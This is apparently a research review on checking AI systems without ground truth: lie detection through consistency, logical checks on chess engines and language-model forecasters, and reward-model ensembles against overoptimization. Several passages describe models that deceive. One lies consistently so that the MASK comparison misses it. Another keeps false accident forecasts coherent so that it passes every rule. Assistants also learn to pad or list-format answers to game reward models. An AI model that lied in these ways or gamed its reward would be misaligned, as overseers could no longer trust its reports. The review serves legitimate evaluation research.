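Comparing a person's statements over time was almost useless for detecting lies, because liars and honest people were about equally consistent. Good liars often just repeat what they said before, as *Does testimonial inconsistency indicate memory inaccuracy and deception?* explains. Honest people reconstruct the event each time they recall it, according to *Police Officers' Perceptions of Inconsistency*, so they add some details and lose others. *The effect of credibility assessment techniques on consistency and subsequent memory* cites an experiment in which details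 that people added in a second interview were 87% accurate and those they left out were 93% accurate, close to the 95% for details they repeated. Only details that contradicted earlier statements were much less accurate, at 49%.

*Discriminating Between Statements of True and False Intent* (Granhag, Mac Giolla and colleagues) notes that liars can be as consistent as truth-tellers, both about their plans and about past events. Interviewers have therefore looked for ways to make a prepared story harder to maintain. *The inconsistent suspect* (Vredeveldt, van Koppen and Granhag, 2013) reviews three: asking unexpected questions, making the interview mentally demanding, and holding back evidence until the suspect has given an account that it might contradict. Masip, Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues (2016) combined several such measures in *Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception*, asking detailed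 questions about an alibi, telling people to answer quickly, and repeating the interview a week later without warning.

A person may forget details of a lie between interviews. A language model usually cannot see its previous conversations, but its weights are the same in each one, so if training has given it a settled habit of denying something, it can repeat the denial in any number of conversations without having to remember a story. The French translation task worked like an unexpected question because it drew on the hidden belief without asking about it.

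### Lies that pass the comparison

MASK detects lies that a model tells only under pressure. A dishonest model passes if it gives the same false answer to the neutral questions. In the tomato example, a model that knows the true origin but always answers "Italy" gets the same result as an honest model that is mistaken. The models that concealed the user's gender would also pass, because they denied their knowledge when asked directly, without pressure.

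Ground truth can help an evaluator detect lies about ordinary facts. If a model is wrong about tomatoes but right about far more obscure plants, the evaluator has reason to suspect it is lying. The evaluator cannot make this kind of comparison to detect lies about a hidden goal.

Researchers also cannot easily estimate how many of these lies a detector would miss. To include a lie in a test, they must first show that the model believes something else, which Cooney and colleagues recognise is itself a form of lie detection. Their tests therefore required models that revealed their beliefs somewhere. A lie-detection contest run by the research group EleutherAI had a similar limit. According to the group's *Aletheia retrospective*, the organisers labelled a response as a lie if it contradicted the answer the model consistently gave when not under pressure. A model that lied both with and without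 pressure would have counted as honest, and a detector that caught it would have lost points.

Researchers have also begun to use the comparison for training. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which AI agents and human researchers both proposed ways to make models more honest under pressure. The best proposals from each side trained the model to answer a pressured request the way it answers a plain one. The human version uses the model's own answers to a prompt that encourages honesty as targets, and focuses on questions where the model is known to give in. It also includes cases in which the user is right, so that the model does not learn to contradict everyone.

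This should reduce lies that depend on pressure, although Africa and Mani found that other kinds of consistency training often made sycophancy worse. The method relies on the model answering honestly without pressure. If a model also lies when asked the plain question, that lie becomes the target answer, and training teaches the model to repeat it under pressure.

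## Checking forecasts and chess evaluations against the rules of logic

Evaluators can use logical checks to find errors without knowing what a system believes. The checks are useful when the system outperforms its evaluators, because a person who cannot judge any single answer may still notice that two answers conflict.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turn this idea into a general method. Suppose a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the football World Cup. Nobody can yet say whether that is right, but the model must also give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, since a team that goes out cannot win. In general, if people can verify that some inputs x₁, x₂, … stand in a relation P, and this guarantees that the correct answers stand in a relation Q, then a model f is consistent if, for all inputs,

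P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

A single violation proves that at least one of the answers is wrong.

### Chess engines that contradict themselves

Chess engines already play far better than people. Anyone can measure an engine's overall strength by counting its wins, but no person can supply the correct evaluation of a difficult position. Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that rates each position from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) to 1 (a certain win). They changed positions in ways that should leave the rating the same:

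| Change to the position | Positions tested | Rating moved by more than 0.05 | Rating moved by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Play the engine's own recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Swap the two players' pieces | 400,000 | 0.4% | Less than 0.01% |

The first rule covers only positions without pawns or castling, because only pawn moves and castling depend on which way the board faces. The researchers generated these positions artificially and took the others from a database of real games.

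Large contradictions were rare but serious. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate of Black's chances fell to 0%, because the move allowed White to checkmate.

Letting Leela search eight times as many positions before answering reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly altered and recombined positions to make the contradictions larger, found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling did. A low failure rate can therefore mean that the evaluator did not search hard enough for failures. Stockfish, another superhuman engine, also broke all four rules in some positions.

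Leela is a strong player despite these failures. The checks found specific mistakes that its record of wins would not reveal, but an evaluator could not use the checks to rank engines by strength. The researchers note that consistency varies among engines of different designs and does not necessarily follow playing strength.

### Early tests on forecasts and legal decisions

Fluri and colleagues also tested two OpenAI language models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, on forecasts of events years away. They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.2 as strong.

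| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question does not change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities that can only rise, or only fall, do so in the forecasts | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

For example, the third rule applies to the men's 100-metre world record, which cannot get slower over time. Random variation between answers accounted for less than 20% of the strong violations the researchers had found with reworded questions. They measured this variation by asking the same question four times in identical words.

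GPT-4 was much better than its predecessor on every rule except the last, Bayes' rule. The researchers take this as a sign that complex checks may keep exposing errors as models improve. However, their score for Bayes' rule is the square root of the gap between the two sides, so a gap of 0.04 counts as a strong violation, whereas the negation rule requires a gap of 0.2. The failure rates for different rules are therefore not directly comparable.

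In the legal tests, the rules came from common principles of justice as well as logic. GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then decided again after the researchers made each suspect's criminal record better or worse. In 78 cases (5%), it denied bail at first but granted it when the record was worse. Another model predicted whether a case involved a human rights violation. It rarely changed its prediction when the researchers reworded a random fact, but half of its "no violation" predictions flipped when they reworded the fact the model weighted most.

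### Why incoherent probabilities guarantee a loss

Philosophers call probabilities coherent if they obey the axioms of probability. The classic argument for coherence is the Dutch book argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces to a passing remark by Frank Ramsey. The argument treats probabilities as prices. A forecaster who gives event A a probability of 0.60 should consider 0.60 a fair price at which to buy or sell a ticket that pays 1.00 if A happens.

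Suppose the forecaster also prices a ticket on "not A" at 0.50. A bookmaker sells the forecaster both tickets for 1.10. Exactly one will pay out, so the forecaster gets back 1.00 and loses 0.10 either way. If the two prices had added up to 0.90, the bookmaker would have bought both tickets and made the same profit. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book, and one exists against any set of prices that breaks the axioms of probability. In 1955, John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse, that no finite set of bets can guarantee a loss if the prices satisfy the axioms.

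Critics object that incoherent forecasters may never lose anything, because they can decline to bet and may never meet a bookmaker who exploits their prices. The same prices would even guarantee them a gain if they took the opposite side of each bet. These are good objections to the claim that incoherence is always irrational, but they matter less to an evaluator, who only needs to know that the prices cannot all be right.

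The converse Dutch book theorem rules out only guaranteed losses for a coherent forecaster. A coherent forecaster who charges 0.10 for a ticket that pays 1 if it rains would still soon go broke in a place where it rains nine days out of ten.

### Coherence and the Brier score

Researchers usually measure the accuracy of forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probabilities and the outcomes:

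Brier score = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − Yᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the forecast for event i, and Yᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1.

The arguments in *Dutch Book Arguments* have a counterpart for scores of this kind. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) proves that for every incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set scores better in every outcome. It also proves that no set of forecasts scores better than a coherent set in every outcome. The table applies both results to the example above.

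| Forecasts for A and "not A" | Score if A happens | Score if A does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 and 0.50 (incoherent) | 0.2050 | 0.3050 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 (coherent) | 0.2025 | 0.3025 |
| 0.10 and 0.90 (coherent) | 0.8100 | 0.0100 |

Removing the contradiction improves the score by 0.0025 in either case, much less than the difference in score between the two coherent forecasts. Logic alone is not enough to tell which of those forecasts is better.

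### A forecaster that knows nothing

A program that answers 50% to every question has a Brier score of exactly 0.25, whatever happens, because every error is 0.5 and its square is 0.25. It is useless, yet it satisfies the negation rule, since 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. It also satisfies the rule

P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B)

because both sides equal 1.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses ten rules, and a forecaster that always answers 50% passes seven of them. One of the three it fails is the rule that P(A and B) must equal P(A) × P(B given A), because it gives 0.5 for the left side and 0.25 for the right. Paleka and colleagues recognise that a bad forecaster can pass a few rules this way, but they expect a wide variety of rules to be hard to satisfy without a consistent picture of the world.

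Forecasts can be consistent without being informative. A program could assign 50% to every basic question, treat the events as independent, and calculate the rest from that, giving 25% for two events together, 75% for at least one of them, and 50% for one given the other. It can pass all ten rules. The program must identify how the questions relate to each other, but it needs no information about elections or economies, and its Brier score on the basic questions is still 0.25.

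### Scoring contradictions by a trader's profit

To compare violations of different rules, Paleka and colleagues calculate how much a trader could earn from them. A bookmaker with fixed prices could lose without limit, so they assume prices that move as the trader buys and sells. A trader who moves the price of a ticket from p₀ to p earns log(p/p₀) if the event happens and log((1 − p)/(1 − p₀)) if it doesn't. The violation score is the largest profit that the trader can guarantee. For an event and its opposite, this is

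V = −2 log(√[P(A)(1 − P(not A))] + √[(1 − P(A))P(not A)])

For the forecasts of 0.60 and 0.50, the trader moves the prices to about 0.55 and 0.45 and earns about 0.01 either way. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed when this score is 0.01 or more, so that small random differences don't count as failures. The same error scores higher when a forecast is close to 0 or 1. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also add up to a total that is off by 0.10, but they score about 0.057.

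The researchers built forecasters from eight language models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They used 242 questions from prediction websites and 1,000 generated from news articles. The outcomes were all known, so they could compare violations with Brier scores. They left out forecasters with Brier scores worse than 0.25, since including them would have made the correlations look stronger.

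In the table, a positive correlation means that forecasters with larger violations were less accurate.

| Rule | Does always answering 50% pass? | Correlation, prediction websites | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | Yes | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Rewording does not change the forecast | Yes | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| If A implies B, P(A) is at most P(B) | Yes | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B) | Yes | 0.20 | 0.02 |
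| P(A and B) lies within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | Yes | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| P(A or B) lies within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | Yes | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| P(A) is the average of its probabilities with and without B, weighted by P(B) and P(not B) | Yes | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | No | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) | No | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| The same rule for three events | No | 0.78 | 0.75 |
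| All ten combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The three rules that the constant forecaster fails had the highest correlations with accuracy on the news questions, and two of them did on the website questions. A likely reason is that a forecaster can satisfy the other rules by staying close to 50%, while multiplying probabilities correctly takes some understanding of how events depend on each other. On the news questions, forecasters who followed the negation rule, the simplest of all, more closely tended to be less accurate.

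Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that part of the overall correlation reflects general ability. Models' error rates on MMLU, an exam of general academic knowledge, correlated with the Brier score at 0.55 on the website questions and 0.38 on the news questions, not far below the correlations for the combined checks. A second violation score, based on how much random noise one would expect, correlated more strongly, at 0.85 and 0.66. All these figures are uncertain because there were so few forecasters.

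Even the reasoning models of the time often failed the checks. OpenAI's o1-mini broke the negation rule on 58% of the website questions. Paleka and colleagues also published 3,000 checks on questions whose answers won't be known until 2028.

### Forcing forecasts to be consistent

If consistent forecasters tend to be more accurate, making a forecaster more consistent might improve its accuracy. Paleka and colleagues tested this by replacing GPT-4o-mini's forecasts with the prices the trader would choose, up to four times in succession, and found no reliable gain in accuracy overall. On the news questions, enforcing the negation rule reduced violations of it from 43% to 9%, but the Brier score worsened from 0.185 to 0.201. Violations of the rule limiting P(A and B) rose from 20% to 65%. Enforcing consistency between rewordings improved the Brier score slightly, to 0.175.

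GPT-4 showed a similar trade-off in 2023, when Fluri and colleagues prompted it to consider each question together with its opposite. Strong violations of the negation rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but strong violations of the rewording rule rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

The 2007 theorem guarantees that a correction improves the total score across all the related questions, but the score on any one question can still get worse. If A happens, moving its forecast from 0.60 to 0.55 worsens the score on A, and the total improves only because the score on "not A" improves by more. An evaluator who scores only the original question will see a worse score here.

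Removing a contradiction between two forecasts can make one of them less accurate. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model that gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning an election by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. These forecasts contradict each other because every win by at least 5% is also a win by at least 1%. Setting both to 45% removes the contradiction. This improves both forecasts if the true chances are 50% and 40%, but if they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was right and is now wrong.

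Yuan and colleagues therefore use the reasoning behind each forecast to help decide which one to change. They gave GPT-5.1 access to web search and asked it about 1,587 events, along with related questions such as whether the opposite of each event would happen. They then trained a smaller model to read each group of related forecasts, with the reasoning behind them, and revise the forecasts. The training rewarded consistency, staying close to the original forecasts, and accuracy on past questions with known outcomes. The table compares this method with others; negative numbers are improvements.

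| Method | Brier score | Violations of rules about totals | Violations of rules about order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that satisfies every rule | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1, prompted to make the forecasts consistent | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |
| Average of ten forecasts for each question | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Trained model | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Trained model without the reward for consistency | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
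| Trained model without the reasoning | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Trained model that sees ten forecasts of one question, but no related questions | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |

The two methods that removed every contradiction had very different effects on accuracy, and one of them made it worse. Without the reward for consistency, the trained model was about as accurate but much less consistent. The related questions also added little to accuracy, since a model given only repeated forecasts of the same question did almost as well. Most of the accuracy gain seems to come from using ground truth, in the form of known outcomes, to learn how to weigh the reasoning.

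### Noise and the way of asking

Some of GPT-5.1's contradictions were noise. Averaging ten forecasts for each question reduced its squared error on the negation rule by 76%, compared with the 90% expected if the errors were random and independent. But when a question had several mutually exclusive outcomes, averaging reduced the squared error in their total probability by only 21%. Those probabilities failed to add up to 100% in much the same way each time, so averaging more forecasts would not remove the error.

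The way an evaluator obtains probabilities can also affect how badly a model fails a check. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), the open model Qwen3.8-27B violated the negation rule by 0.293 when the test used its probabilities for the first token of its answer, and by 0.122 when it stated a probability in words. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) distinguishes between asking for related probabilities in independent conversations and asking for them all in one conversation. Coherence within one conversation is a weaker requirement, because the model can see its earlier answers and adjust the later ones to match.

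### Errors found, correctness not certified

Fluri and colleagues present their checks as a way to find bugs, and write that "finding nothing does not mean an absence of bugs". On this view, passing the checks certifies nothing, so the constant forecaster is a problem only when the checks are used as a score, as Paleka and colleagues propose for questions whose answers are years away. They warn that a model trained to satisfy the checks could learn to pass them without becoming more accurate, and suggest having an adversary invent new checks that the model is likely to fail. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) reports that several studies have since trained models to give more coherent probabilities, which makes the warning more pressing.

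The method also works less well for forecasts that influence events. A public prediction that a bank will fail may cause it to fail, while a prediction that it is safe may keep it open. Either of these contradictory forecasts could be correct if it were the one published.

Fluri and colleagues hope that consistency checks can also help detect lies, because they assume it is easier to be consistent when telling the truth. They thought GPT-4's contradictions almost certainly came from poor reasoning, not hidden goals. As models reason better, they expect contradictions to become rarer and a better sign of lying. They have some sympathy with AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger's argument that detecting a deceptive model from its behaviour is probably harder than avoiding one, which would favour methods that examine a model's internal workings. They test behaviour anyway, on the grounds that such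 tests already work.

Better reasoning would also help a deceptive model keep its false forecasts consistent. Suppose a model estimates a 30% risk of an accident at a chemical plant but reports 1%. It could also report a 99% chance of no accident and lower its reported chances of fires, leaks and explosions to match. Its forecasts would then satisfy every rule in this section.

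## Ensembles of reward models

Logical checks require questions whose answers constrain each other, such as how likely an event is to happen and how likely it is not to. Requests for a summary or friendly advice can't be paired in this way. Developers use a reward model to train assistants on such requests, and some try to catch the reward model's mistakes by training several and comparing their scores.

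A reward model learns from pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a person has marked the better one. It gives each response a score r, and training adjusts the scores until

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

fits people's choices as well as possible. A lead of 2 points, for example, corresponds to an 88% chance of being preferred. Developers can use the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning. They can also use them in best-of-n selection, where the assistant writes n responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score.

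### Overoptimization

Both methods favour good responses, but they also favour responses that the reward model overrates. True quality rises with the score at first, but past a certain point it falls while the score keeps rising. Researchers call this overoptimization.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect using a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard, because human judgments would have been too expensive. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's choices between pairs of responses. They then optimised an assistant against a proxy and tracked how the gold model scored the assistant's responses.

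They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, which is zero for the original assistant and grows as its distribution of responses moves away from the original one. For best-of-n selection it is log n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the change in the gold score followed these formulas:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

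Here α sets the early gain and β sets how fast the proxy's errors overtake it. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, best-of-n selection does best at d = 2, where it chooses among about 150 responses and gains 1 point. Choosing among 22,000 responses gains only 0.75 points.

Random noise in the proxy's scores would not explain the fall in true quality. If a score is true quality plus independent noise of equal variance, both normally distributed, a response that scores 4 points above average is on average 2 points better, so true quality still rises with the score. For quality to fall, the errors must get worse as the responses become less like the training data. Gao and colleagues give the example of a proxy trained on answers where the longer one was always better. It keeps rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

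More preference data delays the fall in gold score, but the delay grows slowly with the amount of data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, including a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters. The highest gold score that best-of-n selection reached grew roughly with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √log M only from 2.5 to 3.6. In the paper's theory, the KL divergence that the data can support grows with log M, so doubling it requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons.

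### Three ways to combine the scores

An ensemble consists of several reward models trained on the same comparisons. The models should agree on responses similar to those in the data, because the data show which responses are better. On unfamiliar responses, each model has to extrapolate. If the models extrapolate differently, their disagreement is a sign that the scores are unreliable.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of turning k scores into one:

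- the mean, (1/k) Σ rᵢ
- the minimum, which is the lowest of the scores
- the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores, where λ sets the size of the penalty

The table applies them to three invented responses, with λ = 0.5.

| Response | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Bad, but one model overrates it | 8, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 3.2 | 2 | 0.3 |
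| Bad, but every model overrates it | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5.0 | 5 | 5.0 |

If only the first two responses are available, the mean selects the bad one and the other two rules select the good one. All three rules rank the last response highest.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules come from one cautious formula:

combined score = −t log[(1/k) Σ e^(−rᵢ/t)]

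As t grows, the result approaches the mean, and as t approaches zero, it approaches the minimum. If the scores are normally distributed, the result equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2t. The second response's scores in the table are far from normally distributed. At t = 1, which corresponds to λ = 0.5, the formula gives that response 2.2, while the variance penalty gives it 0.3, which is lower than any of the five models' scores. The penalty also depends on a poor estimate of the variance, since with five models the typical error is about 71% of the true value.

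### Results with a gold model

Coste and colleagues used a gold model with 7 billion parameters, trained on human preferences, and ensembles of five proxies. The five learned from the same data and differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights of the final scoring layer and the order of the training examples. Human annotators often disagree about which response is better, so in half the experiments the researchers reversed 25% of the labels.

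In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 responses, all three rules beat the average single proxy. Their final gold scores were up to about 30% higher with clean labels and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no overoptimization, but the mean did when the labels were noisy.

Reinforcement learning was harder to control. The minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization but did not stop it until the researchers added a KL penalty, which lowers the reward for moving away from the original assistant:

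reward = R − c log(π / π₀)

Here π and π₀ are the probabilities that the current and original assistants give to the response. With either cautious rule, c = 0.01 was enough and barely reduced quality. A single proxy needed c = 0.2, which made the assistant noticeably worse. Gao and colleagues had found that a KL penalty alone had only the same effect as stopping training early, though they suspected that this depended on their settings. A KL penalty plausibly complements an ensemble because it discourages all unfamiliar responses, including those that every proxy overrates.

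With noisy labels, the proxies' disagreement grew about 2.5-fold when the assistant was trained on their mean score, but only by about 20% when the variance penalty was added. Coste and colleagues take this as a hint that the penalty stops the assistant from exploiting individual proxies. This is weak evidence on its own, because the penalty directly rewards low disagreement, and disagreement would also fall if the assistant found responses that all five proxies overrate.

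The gold standard in these experiments is a model whose choices count as correct by definition. If it favours long answers regardless of quality, an assistant that learns to pad its answers appears to improve. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their setup, and add that the results might not transfer to human judgments because reward models may resemble one another. The choice of standard can matter a great deal. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) compared two models from different families that could each have served as the standard. The rank correlation between their scores was 0.42 on school maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

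### Errors that the whole ensemble shares

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion with reward models trained on human-labelled data. They pretrained a language model five times at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each copy five times. They then compared pretraining ensembles, whose five members came from different pretraining runs, with fine-tuning ensembles, whose five members shared one pretraining run and differed only in the fine-tuning seed.

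The three tasks were summarising Reddit posts, replying helpfully in a dialogue, and writing summaries that a source document supports. The 25 reward models for each task and size were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But on the first two tasks, which had preference data, two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best.

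Diversity from pretraining helped more than diversity from fine-tuning. In best-of-n selection on the Reddit task, with the largest reward models, the chosen summaries beat the original assistant's as follows:

| Reward model | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single model (average) | 85.3% |
| Fine-tuning ensemble | 87.3% |
| Pretraining ensemble | 90.0% |

The choice of rule for combining scores made little difference. The mean was usually the best or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse than the other rules. In reinforcement learning, overoptimization was most common with single reward models and rarest with pretraining ensembles.

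A larger reward model trained on the same preference data was the judge for these results. Eisenstein and colleagues suspected it might share the ensembles' errors, so they also used PaLM 2, a Google language model not trained on those data, as a judge. In reinforcement learning, PaLM 2's evaluations showed more overoptimization than the larger reward model's.

They then looked at what the assistants had learned to write. The pretraining ensemble, using the mean, had not prevented any of these changes:

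- In the dialogue task, about half of the replies came to use a list format, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies in the human data.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied about twice as much text from the original post. People had preferred slightly longer summaries with slightly more copying, and training greatly exaggerated both preferences.
- In the factual task, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a summary that asserts less is less likely to contain an unsupported claim.

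Three of the ensemble's five members, when used alone, also raised the share of lists to about 50%. A stricter rule than the mean for combining the members' scores might therefore have limited this increase. It would have been less likely to prevent the loss of numbers, because training against any of the five members removed them.

Eisenstein and colleagues draw an explanation from earlier research on ensembles. Members tend to disagree about borderline cases, where small differences between them change the result. Far from the training data, they can all extend the same pattern in the same direction and agree with high confidence. Optimisation moves the assistant's responses towards these regions because the scores there are high.

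Pretraining several models takes a lot of compute, so other researchers have looked for ensembles that need less. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues used one network with three final scoring layers and took the minimum of the three scores. This ensemble's gold scores were similar to those of three separate reward models. Sharing a network saves memory and time, but the similar results may also mean that separate reward models built from one pretrained model add little diversity. Ahmed and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving in which the uncertainty of an ensemble with a shared network was only weakly related to its errors.

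### How much averaging can remove

Suppose each of n reward models makes errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum contains n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the error variance of the average:

[nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Adding models shrinks only the second term. The table shows how much of a single model's error variance remains.

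| Correlation of errors | 5 models | 20 models | Unlimited models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 5% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 52.5% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 92% | 90.5% | 90% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the first five models remove 40% of the variance, and adding more can remove at most another 10%.

Afrin and Shihab estimated the correlation for four open reward models from three families, and found that averaging them was about as good as averaging 1.5 independent models. The formula implies a correlation of about 0.56, at which an unlimited number of such models would be worth only 1.8 independent ones.

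The paper itself proves that its estimate of 1.5 could be too low or too high, because it measures errors against a fifth reward model. Whenever the fifth model underrates a response, the other four all seem to overrate it. Independent noise in the fifth model therefore looks exactly like an error that the other four share, which would make the estimate too low. Any error that the fifth model shares with the other four disappears from the measurement, which would make the estimate too high.

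### What disagreement measures

Each model's error can be split into a part c that all the models share and a part uᵢ that is specific to model i. If the parts are independent and the specific parts have equal variance, then

error variance of the average = Var(c) + Var(u)/n

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (n − 1)/n

where disagreement is the variance of the n scores around their average. The shared part does not appear in the second line, because it raises or lowers every score equally.

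The expected disagreement and the error variance of the ensemble's average add up to Var(c) + Var(u), which is the error variance σ² of a single model. For five models with σ² = 1, uncorrelated errors give an expected disagreement of 0.8 and an average with error variance 0.2. At a correlation of 0.9, the disagreement is 0.08 and the error variance of the average is 0.92. Among ensembles whose members are equally accurate, the one whose members disagree least therefore has the average with the highest error variance. Within one ensemble, unusually high disagreement about a response is still a reason to distrust its score, since at least one of the models must be wrong about it.

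No analysis of the scores alone can find the error that all the models share. Afrin and Shihab prove this by showing that adding any amount h to a response's true quality and subtracting h from every model's error leaves all the scores unchanged. For example, five models would all give a response a 5 if it deserved a 5, but also if it deserved a 3 and every model added 2 points for its length. To tell these cases apart, a developer needs information from outside the ensemble or an assumption about how the errors arise.

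### Which shared errors change the choice

Errors shared by every reward model in an ensemble are dangerous when they vary between responses to the same prompt. If every model adds 2 points to answers in list format, a worse answer can win because it is a list. Adding 2 points to all answers to medical questions is harmless, because answers compete only with other answers to the same prompt, so the best one still wins.

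Their effect grows with the number of responses the ensemble can choose from. Afrin and Shihab show that when the ensemble picks the best of K responses, it overrates its choice on average by at most

b + √(2v log K)

The offset b is the same for every response to the prompt, so it does not affect the choice. For normally distributed errors, v is the error variance of the average. With σ² = 1 and K = 100, the second term is 3.0 for a single model, 2.4 for five models with a correlation of 0.5, and 2.1 for an unlimited number of models with that correlation.

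The formula also shows how much extra searching an ensemble allows. Five such models reach the single model's limit of 3.0 when they are used to choose among about 2,150 responses instead of 100, and an unlimited number of models reach it at 10,000. An ensemble with shared errors therefore delays the problem. Reinforcement learning may reach it sooner than the formula suggests, because the formula assumes that the errors stay the same size during the search, but the assistant produces more of the responses that the models overrate as it learns.

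### Tests with newer models

Afrin and Shihab also ran a test that used ground truth, not a model's judgement, to decide which solutions were correct. A very small language model wrote 32 solutions to each of 120 school maths problems, and scores from five reward models were used to pick one solution per problem. Picking by the average of the five scores gave a correct solution for 10% of the problems, although about 37% of the problems had at least one. Picking with a single reward model did worse by 2.8 percentage points, averaged across the five (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). The minimum and the variance penalty each reached 10.8%, which is not meaningfully different from the mean. The test is narrow, since only about 3% of the generated solutions were correct.

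Replacing one reward model with several smaller ones of the same total size can make results worse. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) compared a single reward model with an ensemble of three smaller ones that had about the same total size and used the variance penalty. The table shows how often the trained assistant's response beat a human-written reference response, as judged by a larger reward model or GPT-4.1 nano.

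| Task and assistant | Before reinforcement learning | One reward model | Three smaller ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% |
| Reddit summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% |
| Reddit summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% |
| Reddit summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% |
| General instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% |
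| General instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% |

The ensemble did worse than the single reward model on every summarisation test. It did better on general instructions, but only because training against the single reward model had made the assistant worse than it was at the start. The ensemble prevented most or all of that damage but did not clearly improve the assistant.

Smaller members probably make more errors each, and three scores are very few for a variance penalty. By the formula that Hahami and colleagues use, the typical error in a variance estimated from three scores is as large as the variance itself. However, larger members did not prevent the ensemble's failure in the Pythia 1B test. Most of the ensemble's results for the larger assistants and for general instructions come from a single training run, and Ono and colleagues were testing the ensemble against their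 own method, which gives less weight to responses whose ranking would flip after a small change to the reward model. Their method did better than the ensemble in all six tests, but it also failed when the KL penalty was very small.

### Fresh human comparisons

Developers can get the missing outside information by asking people to compare the responses that the optimised assistant now writes, then training a new reward model on their answers. If the assistant has started to write everything as a list, people can mark down the lists that do not help. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their formula for reinforcement learning. If a developer divides the same total distance d into k equal stages and trains a new reward model before each, the final gold score becomes

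R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

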